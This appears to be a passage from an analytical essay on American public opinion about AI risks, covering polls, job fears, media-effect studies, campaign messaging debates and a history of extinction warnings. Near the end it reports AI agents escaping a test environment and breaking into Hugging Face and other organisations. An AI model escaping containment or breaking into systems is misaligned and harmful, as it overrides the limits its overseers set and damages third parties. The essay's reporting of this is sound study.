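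Opposition to local data centers was widespread in 2026, but people can dislike a data center for its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having any view on AI safety. Rating an issue as important also doesn't show which side someone is on. An electrician who hopes to work on a new data center and a neighbor who wants to stop it could both call the issue crucial. We can therefore conclude that AI and its infrastructure mattered to many voters, but we can't tell how many of them cared about the dangers of AI.

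When the exit poll made voters choose one issue from a list instead of rating each separately, the economy came first and democracy second.

### Which risks worry people most

The ABC, Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026 is more specific than any of these. Interviewers asked 2,545 adults about several possible consequences of AI, though some questions went to only half of them. The table shows the share who called each one a high risk.

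| Possible consequence | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| AI eliminates many jobs | 65% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

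Hacking had just been in the news because several AI developers had disclosed that summer that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. A single poll can't show whether that coverage pushed hacking to the top. Repeating the question a year later, after a quieter summer, would be a fair test. If the share naming hacking fell sharply while the share naming jobs held steady, concern about hacking would seem to depend on events.

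The 62% for losing the ability to make decisions is surprisingly high, given how little coverage cognitive risks received in the 27-country news study. Among adults under 50, the share was 67%. People may have formed this view from watching themselves, their children or their colleagues use chatbots. If so, the issue is already partly obtrusive and may need less press coverage than extinction does to hold public attention.

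Extinction came last by a wide margin, but a third of adults still called it a high risk. Even among Republicans, the group least likely to do so, about one in four did.

### Job loss as a lasting worry

The fear that machines will take people's jobs has the longest history of any worry about AI. In 1964 Congress responded to similar fears by creating a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a survey of 2,051 adults, describes the loss of jobs to AI as "a long-standing concern in previous polling".

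Gallup has repeatedly asked employed Americans whether they worry that technology will soon make their own jobs obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% did in 2026, up 7 points in a year. The share also rose 7 points between 2021 and 2023, from 15% to 22%.

Gallup's *Work and Education* (2026) reports that the August 2026 poll included only 507 employed adults. If the 2025 sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the difference between the two years would be roughly 7 points, after allowing for Gallup's weighting. The rise from 20% in 2025 to 27% in 2026 is therefore at the edge of what chance could produce. The rise from 15% in 2021 to 27% in 2026 is too large to be explained by chance.

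The fear also seems to have persisted while the press largely ignored it. About one worker in seven worried about obsolescence in 2021, although mass job loss was almost absent from the 2021–22 newspaper articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied. The share of worried workers rose after coverage of AI surged. This suggests that news coverage adds to a worry people already have from thinking about their own work.

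Many more people worry about AI taking jobs when the question is about the country than when it is about their own household. In June 2026, 53% of adults worried that AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work, 37% did not, and 10% were unsure or gave no answer (Konduparty, 2026). The survey covered 4,531 adults and had a margin of error of 1.5 points (Ipsos, 2026). In August 2025, 71% were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. Because the questions differed in scope, the 18-point gap does not show that fear fell over those ten months.

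Some of the gap between Gallup's 27% and the household figure arises because a household can have more than one worker. If two workers in a home each had an independent 27% chance of worrying, the chance that at least one worried would be 1 − 0.73², or about 47%. People also tend to be more pessimistic about the nation than about themselves. The CBS survey found that more workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder, even though they tended to think it would reduce the total number of jobs.

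Another Pew series covers worry about the job market in general. It records the share of adults who are very concerned about people who want to work being unable to find jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) has figures going back to September 2021, including these:

| Very concerned that people can't find work | All adults | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 29% | 23% | 34% |
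| January 2024 | 31% | 30% | 32% |
| September 2024 | 40% | 42% | 38% |
| April 2025 | 41% | 28% | 54% |
| January 2026 | 45% | 32% | 59% |
| October 2026 | 48% | 34% | 59% |

The question doesn't mention AI, so AI may not explain the rise from 29% to 48%. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that employment was growing strongly in the months before June 2026, which makes AI a more plausible explanation. But party loyalty also affects the answers. Between September 2024 and April 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency, concern fell by 14 points among Republicans and rose by 16 among Democrats, while the overall figure moved by one point. A similar swing could occur in any series on AI and jobs without showing in the total.

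People can picture either unemployment or a machine uprising without understanding the technology. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told an Associated Press reporter that his main concern was job loss, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running day and night on the local interstate. He also brought up the robots in the film *Terminator* (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times). Both fears count as simple by the standard set out earlier, but only the fear of job loss involved a road he knew and the job he did. This may be one reason job loss attracts so much more concern than extinction.

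### Why so few people call AI the top problem

A result near zero could mean that people barely think about AI, or that they are quite alarmed about it but more alarmed about something else, because the open-ended question only measures what they put first. Gallup's respondents gave about 1.3 answers each in July. If every American considered AI the country's third most serious problem, almost nobody would mention it, and Gallup would report about the same figure as it does now.

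Americans had larger worries than AI in 2026. In Pew's October survey, half of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, but 73% were very concerned about the price of food and consumer goods, and 74% about the price of gasoline and energy. In January, before the conflict with Iran began, 43% had been very concerned about energy prices. Even drivers who didn't follow events in the Persian Gulf noticed the increase when they bought gasoline. By that autumn, no AI harm had affected so many people so directly, except possibly job losses, and many of the job cuts announced by June were at technology companies.

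In the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. Downs expected attention to fade when the arrangements that cause a problem also benefit a majority. AI fits that description fairly well, although the benefits seem modest to most people, as only 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive.

Satisfaction with the government doesn't explain the figures for AI, though Wlezien's account of salience suggests that people may stop naming a problem when they think the government is handling it well. Two-thirds of adults in the same poll thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, and two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

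The parties gave voters little reason to put AI first. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of adults in July agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest figure for any of the 12 policy areas in the survey. The budget deficit was next at 33%, and Franklin, the Marquette pollster, saw no one taking the lead on either issue. Voters also largely agreed on the general aim. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 91% considered AI guardrails important, so promising them does not set a candidate apart from an opponent who promises the same.

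Gallup's technology figures show little sign that this changed during 2026. The polls on AI's importance can't show a trend because the pollsters didn't ask a comparable question in earlier midterms. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two rounds of the same questions, but interviews for the second ended on July 19. A third round would better test whether the summer's incidents affected opinion.

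The clearest change was in which party Americans trusted more on AI. They were roughly evenly split in April, but by October Democrats led by 26% to 19%, although 49% still trusted neither. Democratic voters were much more likely than Republican voters to call AI very important to their vote (54% to 34%). About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

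A party dispute over AI could draw more attention to the issue, since candidates would have a reason to keep raising it, but it could also make concern less stable. Worry about AI among Democrats rose 10 points between the Fox News polls of 2023 and 2025, a period in which their party lost the White House. If their worry partly reflects distrust of the president, some of it may disappear when a Democrat next holds the office, as Republicans' worry about jobs did in 2025.

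## Whether coverage and messages cause lasting concern

Americans' worry about AI rose sharply in 2023, in the same months that news coverage of AI rose, and then stayed high. Coverage may have caused the worry, but ChatGPT's launch could have caused both. Some researchers have tracked the news, public opinion and politicians to see which changes first. These studies can cover months or years but can't easily rule out other causes. Other researchers have run experiments that show people headlines or an article and then ask for their views. This method can rule out other causes, but most of the experiments are over within minutes.

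### Public and official attention before ChatGPT

Members of Congress seem to talk more about AI when the public does. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public tweets with the #AI hashtag, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI, all from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to find three frames. The innovation frame covers growth and productivity, the ethics frame covers subjects such as bias, human rights and safety, and the competition frame covers rivalry with China. One message could contain several frames.

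He added up the messages by week and ran two kinds of model. He used one to test, for two groups at a time, whether an unusually busy week for the first was also a busy week for the second, after allowing for the trend in each series. The table shows how much a group's output rose, compared with its weekly average, when the other group's output rose by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week swing. An asterisk marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship.

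| Whose output rose, and with whose | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, with the public | 22.4%* | 20.2%* | 13.1% | 3.7% |
| Congress, with *The New York Times* | 13.1%* | 18.0%* | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| *The New York Times*, with Congress | 8.5%* | 9.0%* | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| The public, with Congress | 2.4%* | 1.7%* | 2.8% | 1.4% |

The 22.4% rise amounts to about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress, based on Schiff's weekly average of 6.66. But 1,477 tweets over three years is about 9.5 a week, which would make the same increase about 16%.

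Schiff's other model handled all three groups together and used each group's output in the previous two weeks to predict what came next. The public again led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. Public tweets accounted for 9 to 10% of the variation in how much Congress talked about AI. Schiff contrasts these results with a 2019 study of 100 policy topics by Pablo Barberá and colleagues, which found that the general public did not lead Congress.

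Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when it talks about AI's economic side, but the evidence for that contrast is weaker than it appears. The plausible ranges calculated from his significance tests run from a 5% fall to a 31% rise for the ethics effect, and from a 4% rise to a 36% rise for the innovation effect. Because these ranges overlap almost completely, finding an effect for innovation but not for ethics doesn't show that ethics has less effect.

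The trends over the three years are better evidence that Congress came to AI ethics some other way. The ethics frame grew from almost none to about half of Congress's AI tweets, but only from 5 or 6% to 8% of the public's. Schiff thinks the public share is low partly because people who post about #AI are likely to be more interested in innovation than the academics and campaigners who work on AI ethics.

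### Why leading in time does not prove cause

Public posts can precede a politician's statement without causing it. Suppose a company demonstrates an impressive chatbot on a Monday. Enthusiasts post about it that afternoon, while a senator's staff take ten days to prepare a statement. The data will show the public leading the senator by more than a week, even though she would have made the same statement if nobody had posted. Schiff's same-week model can't even show who spoke first.

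Schiff acknowledges that his models leave out elections and sudden events, but argues that a hidden cause is less likely where influence seems to run only one way, as it does between the public and Congress. But the slow senator would produce that same pattern. The percentages also exaggerate the imbalance, because one more tweet is a large change for a Congress that sends seven a week and a negligible one for a public that sends 31,000.

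Even if the effect is real, a two-week model can't show whether Congress was still interested three months later. Tweeting about AI also takes very little effort, so it is weak evidence of lasting interest.

### Opinion writers in Sweden

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied who was making arguments about AI in leading Swedish newspapers. They searched the opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023, found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three of the researchers then read each one and judged whether its core argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk.

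Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles and politicians wrote 14. The number of articles rose steeply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of pieces about short-term risks. Over the whole period, 31 articles concerned short-term risks, 11 concerned long-term risks, and the other 32 had no central argument about risk. No politician, charity, campaign group or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term articles.

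Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite leads the debate. This elite did write the most, but the study did not compare the articles with later speeches, bills or opinion polls, so it can't show whether they influenced politicians or the public. The finding matters more because it shows how few people can keep an argument in print. If that one mathematician had lost interest, Swedish readers would have seen about a third fewer opinion articles about long-term risk.

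### Newspaper readers in the Netherlands

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing whether news changes minds, because they interviewed the same Dutch readers repeatedly. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, they examined whether news about ChatGPT was setting off a moral panic, which sociologists define as a short period of intense, hostile public debate that makes a threat look bigger than it is. Sociologists have usually assumed that the news media help to drive such panics.

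The team collected 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and used software to score how positive or negative each sentence about it was. They matched the articles with a four-round survey from the same months, which had 1,212 usable respondents in the first round and 750 in the last. They estimated each person's exposure by multiplying how often the person said they read each outlet by the number of these articles it had run in the four weeks before the interview. For questions about opinion, they also weighted the articles by tone. They controlled for each person's previous answer to look for changes in view, not just differences between readers of different outlets.

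News did make more people aware of ChatGPT. The share of respondents who had heard of it rose from 56% to 88% over the four survey rounds. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the model predicts that 45% of those with fairly low news exposure would do so by the next round, compared with 54% of those with fairly high exposure.

Dubèl and colleagues found no detectable effect of news on how large people expected ChatGPT's impact on society to be, or on whether they expected it to be good or bad. The estimated effect of negative news was −0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. The proportion of negative sentences in the coverage fell during the year. Respondents became slightly more positive, ending just below the midpoint between "worse" and "better" for society.

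This fits agenda-setting theory, which is about how important an issue seems to people rather than their opinion of it. But having heard of ChatGPT shows much less concern than naming AI as the country's top problem.

The result does not prove that coverage has no effect on opinion, for two reasons. First, Dubèl and colleagues asked about reading habits only once, at the start, and a subscriber who skips every story about technology still counts as exposed. Such errors push estimates towards zero, although the same measure was accurate enough to detect the effect on awareness. Second, the study compares readers of different newspapers. If every newspaper reported the same events in much the same tone, coverage could have changed opinion across the whole country by the same amount, and the comparison would not show it.

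Dubèl and colleagues note that because no panic occurred, they could not test whether the press drives one. They suggest that a panic might still come once the effects of chatbots on children are more apparent.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden causes by randomly assigning what people see. The largest one on AI risk tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

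For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

| | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| Study 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
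| Study 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone or politics.

In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. They realised that this mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3 they used all three measures. Study 3's estimates deserve the most weight because participants rated every statement, whereas in the earlier studies they rated one chosen at random from each category.

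The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings compared with the group that saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by luck. The last column gives the probability of the result arising by chance, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
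|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
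| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing it, by about a fifteenth of the five-point scale's range. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, and most estimates show a slight increase in worry. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in Study 3, where the margin of error allows a fall of about 0.2 at most.

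In every group of Study 3, participants thought immediate harm from AI was more likely than existential harm, and that AI was more capable of causing it. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising because an existential catastrophe would have a greater impact almost by definition. Some participants may have used the impact scale to express how seriously they took an outcome.

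These results count against the idea that worrying about extinction makes a person worry less about bias or job loss. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, Hoes makes the point cautiously, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

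The critics also complained that extinction risk draws money, research and official time away from other harms, and these are more limited than people's capacity to worry. Testing whether extinction crowds out other harms in newspapers and legislatures requires data from both.

By February 2024, people in the control group had already been exposed to a year of news about AI, including the well-publicised extinction warnings of 2023. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had already heard the argument. The first wave of coverage could have had a larger effect.

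### Tests of whole articles and videos

Two smaller projects tested longer material and reported much bigger effects. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of risks to humanity's survival, showed 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos, with 50 people per item. Before and after, participants named three possible causes of human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

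After reading an article from *The Economist*, 52% of participants showed greater awareness, which mostly means that AI appeared on their list or moved up it, compared with about 30% for two items from Fox News. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, and the average estimate of AI's chance of causing extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. An article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down, produced the largest rise in that estimate.

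The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. With 50 people per item, the gap between 52% and 30% is barely larger than chance might produce, and it is the widest gap among seven items. The items also differed in content, length and speakers, so trust may explain little of the gap.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. If a researcher asks people what might wipe out humanity, gives them an article about AI doing so, and then asks again, most can guess what answer the researcher hopes for. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Even a forgettable article could also lead people to list AI simply by reminding them of it.

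The Observatory's most useful data are the answers participants gave before the study showed them anything to read. In December 2022, 6.9% listed AI as a possible cause of extinction, and in April 2023, 12.3% did. That is a rise of 78%, although the Observatory reports it as 178%. Demand effects can't explain the increase, because the April participants had seen only ordinary news. However, the samples were small and came from one survey website.

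In a pilot study connected with a course by the education group BlueDot Impact, Noah Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. The texts covered experts' warnings, the way AI takes goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about gradual loss of control. Reading took three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were much more concerned, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

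Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family. He asked people how the text had changed their minds only after they had read it, which left their answers very open to demand effects. Someone who has just read a warning, and may know its sender, has a strong reason to answer "more concerned" whether or not their concern changed.

Wilson's effect size for concern, a Cohen's f of 0.228, measures how much average concern differed between readers of the four texts, though he reads it as a moderate increase in concern. Cohen's f is the spread between the groups' average scores divided by the spread within the groups. If all four texts had greatly increased concern by the same amount, f would still have been zero. The differences he found were small enough to be chance, so although the loss-of-control story scored highest, a larger study could easily produce a different order.

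### How long an effect would have to last

None of these studies shows how people felt a month later. Hoes and Gilardi do not report any follow-up interviews, the Observatory says it examined only short-term effects, and Wilson asked his questions only once.

The experiments also provide little evidence about priorities. The Observatory compared AI with other possible causes of extinction, but not with issues like rent or healthcare. Hoes and Gilardi asked how important other societal issues were, but their main results cover only ratings of AI. An article could therefore raise a voter's concern about AI by a full point without changing where AI ranks among their priorities.

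Follow-ups are hard to run because a fading effect can quickly become too small to measure. Suppose an effect starts at 0.28, as in Hoes and Gilardi's first study, and half of what remains disappears each week. After four weeks it is 0.28 ÷ 16, or less than 0.02. To measure an effect one-sixteenth as large with the same relative precision, researchers need 16² = 256 times as many people, or 768,000 participants instead of 3,000. A follow-up of ordinary size could confirm or rule out a large lasting effect, but it could not tell a tiny effect from none.

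Brief effects can still add up to lasting concern if coverage continues. If people see similar headlines every week, and the effect of each exposure halves every week as before, the total effect approaches 0.56 (0.28 + 0.14 + 0.07 + …), twice that of a single exposure. It would stay at that level for as long as the headlines continued, then fall by half in the first week after they stopped. On a graph, this would look much like the plateau in American worry since 2023.

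Worry could also have stayed high because people changed their minds permanently in 2023, or because they now use AI themselves. A long period with little news coverage of AI would help to separate these explanations, but there hasn't been one.

### Whether to lead with extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners can't wait for that evidence, and they disagree about which harms to talk about. The most developed argument for near harms is by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, and they want governments to prevent it. They just don't think campaigns should open with it. Their argument has five steps:

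1. Governments will regulate AI adequately only under public pressure. When few voters treat an issue as important, officials and lobbyists settle it, and in Washington they currently favour fast development.
2. Extinction warnings have had years of publicity and have not created that pressure.
3. They are unlikely to do so, because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives.
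4. People do respond to harms close to home, especially to jobs and children.
5. If people demand action on those harms, AI will become a political priority, and governments will then adopt measures that reduce the catastrophic risks too.

The evidence is strongest for the fourth step. In June 2025 the team surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In October they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

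Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This order is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people rate immediate harms as more likely, and with polls in which far more Americans call job loss a high risk than call extinction one.

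The method only compares messages with each other, so it would rank the themes from first to last whether all 18 messages were powerful or none would get anyone to sign anything. It also didn't compare AI with other political issues. Each theme had only three messages, which is a small sample. One odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average, and without it that theme scored about zero, meaning people chose its messages as best and worst equally often. A better-written extinction message might likewise have raised that theme's score.

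People in the team's focus groups cared a great deal about their work but rarely saw the threat to their jobs as a political issue. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Even the most compelling message in the set can therefore lead people to retrain instead of getting involved in politics.

The psychological barriers are plausible, but Hoes and Gilardi's results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the idea, that reminders of death make most people dismiss the message. If that were so, extinction headlines should have lowered people's ratings of existential risk or left them unchanged, but the headlines raised those ratings. People might still push the thought away later, which is another reason for follow-up interviews.

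The claim that extinction warnings have failed rests partly on Google data. Trippenbach and colleagues show that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on young people who had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. But Google's index is relative, so a tall spike makes earlier interest look flat. The paper also appeared less than three months after the spike, too soon to know whether the interest would last. Near-term harms have not made AI a leading public priority either, despite the long-standing fear of losing jobs to machines.

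Governments might also act on AI before the public treats it as a priority. Histories of American policy since 1945 suggest that major changes were no more likely on issues the public ranked first. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that they don't need the whole public. They divide their survey respondents into 20 groups and recommend concentrating on a few that already worry about AI and often vote or protest. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", uses AI heavily but is acutely worried about its risks. A few committed groups could keep attention on an issue between surges of wider public interest, much as Hilgartner and Bosk describe.

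The argument then depends on its last step, that support won for one harm will carry over to another. No experiment described here tests this. Hoes and Gilardi's first study found that extinction headlines slightly raised concern about immediate harms, but the effect was weaker in the third study. Campaigners who lead with jobs need the opposite effect, with concern about jobs raising concern about extinction.

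Public concern about AI's effects on jobs and children may well not lead to safeguards against catastrophic risk. A voter who fears for her job may want retraining, a tax on automation or limits on layoffs. A parent may want chatbots kept away from children. Governments could do all of this without requiring any developer to check whether a powerful model can escape human control. Kingdon observed that a policy window closes once officials feel they have dealt with the problem, so a law on children's chatbots might use up the attention its backers hoped to direct to catastrophic risk.

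Campaigners who warn about job losses could also lose trust if people discover that they are mainly worried about extinction. And if AI created more jobs than it destroyed, a movement built on job loss would dissolve, even though the risk of catastrophe might be no smaller.

The best answer to these objections is that some remedies would help whether the victim is one teenager or a whole country, such as a regulator with its own technical staff, a duty to report serious incidents, or legal liability for the harm a system does. Campaigners could use everyday harms to demand these measures without needing voters to care about extinction. But they would have to choose their demands carefully, because the most popular remedy for an everyday harm will often address only that harm.

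Wilson takes the opposite view of campaigning and wants a mass movement about catastrophic risk itself. He thinks people are sceptical because nobody has explained the danger to them. He cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried little or not at all about its risks. Wilson takes this gap to mean that people could be persuaded. It could equally mean that they have considered the idea and find it too remote to worry about, as Trippenbach and colleagues would expect.

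The two sides may also be arguing about conditions that have changed. Trippenbach and colleagues tested their 18 messages in October 2025, before developers disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. At that time, people knew about loss of control from films. If such break-ins continue, loss of control could become concrete enough to compete with jobs as a public concern, and the same messages might rank differently.

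Researchers could test the disputed step directly by showing one group messages about jobs, another messages about extinction, and a third no messages. Two or three months later, they would ask all three groups whether they support safety tests for the most powerful models, and have them choose between those tests and action on another issue, such as healthcare. If the jobs group supported the tests no more than the group shown no messages, leading with jobs would win support for policies on jobs but not for preventing a catastrophe.

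## Catastrophic risk from AI since 2014

The predictions set out earlier imply that catastrophic risk should keep returning to the news and keep people worried, but lead to little legislation. Its history since 2014 is a fair test because prominent people have issued much the same warning many times, and public attention has varied widely from one warning to the next.

### The first warnings

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that outdo people at almost every kind of thinking. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces the argument to a 1965 speculation by I. J. Good. The argument is that AI that can improve itself sets off an intelligence explosion, which produces a superintelligence whose aims prove lethal to people. In October 2014 Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and in December the physicist Stephen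 Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

This first peak is hard to measure, partly because Wikipedia's current series of page views only starts in July 2015. It can't have received heavy newspaper coverage, since the American papers that Vicsek and colleagues studied ran little about AI of any kind until 2015. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, neither American government documents from 2016 nor European Commission documents from 2021 listed societal collapse among AI's risks.

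The first warnings did lead to lasting organisations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, later organised two of the best-known open letters. Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they worried about where AI was heading.

### The letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on March 14, 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the risks.

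On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a 22-word sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported over 350 signatories, including Hinton, Altman and Microsoft's chief technology officer. The organisers chose the word "extinction" because they wanted everyone to understand it the same way. They thought "existential risk" would work like a Rorschach test, according to an article excerpted by The Living Library. Cobb and Elder would have expected the vaguer phrase to spread further.

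Trippenbach and colleagues consider this statement the most successful attempt so far to draw public and media attention to the risk. It also changed how some officials talked. AlgorithmWatch notes that the President of the European Commission was repeating its words by September.

However, the peak was small as a share of AI news. About 2.7% of articles about AI from 2022 to 2024 reported an existential risk, based on figures from the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues. Many people were simply curious about ChatGPT, which was the subject of the most-read article on English Wikipedia in 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

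The public agreed with the sentence much more widely than the news covered it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a national poll in which 70% of voters agreed with the sentence, and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. People could agree with it without putting extinction ahead of other issues.

### The quiet period

Attention had fallen a long way by early 2025, though the evidence comes from observers rather than monthly counts. Wilson, who campaigns on the issue, wrote that existential risk had "mostly dropped out of major media conversations". When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the press mostly covered it as a struggle for control of the company. Stargate, a huge American data center project, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were major AI stories in early 2025, but Wilson saw little coverage of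 what they meant for safety.

Critics of the campaigners remember 2024 as a busy year. Techdirt's *2024* describes an "AI panic" that "further flooded the zone", with advocacy groups proposing licences for developers and criminal liability. This is compatible with accounts of a quiet year, because lobbying can grow while news coverage shrinks. The issue seems to have moved down to the middle level of Hilgartner and Bosk's hierarchy.

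Campaigners tried several times in 2025 to revive public attention to catastrophic risk from AI. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement eventually gathered more signatures than the 2023 letter.

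Five months later, however, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) summed up the years since 2023 with "we moved on" and said people had started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. If the October statement caused a peak in public attention, it was brief. Signing a statement takes only a minute, so the number of signatures doesn't show whether anyone was still thinking about the subject a week later.

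### Break-ins and pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. Also that July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

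Unlike earlier warnings, these events had a named victim, which had reported the intrusion itself, so nobody had to trust a forecast. There were also detailed official accounts. On August 26, OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Company heads had continued building AI after signing a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, but this time companies paused some of their work, which lost them time against their competitors. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported, and in late September the Associated Press reported a wider pause after further incidents.

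The Hugging Face break-in comes close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and rare, and it suggested that greater harm was possible. But the public and officials learned what had happened in stages. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The attack therefore looked like an ordinary hack at first, and there was also little to photograph.

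### The resignation that spread furthest

The largest surge of attention began almost eight weeks later, on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings.

| Who resigned | Date | Reported views of the post |
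|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours; over 13 million that week by another report |
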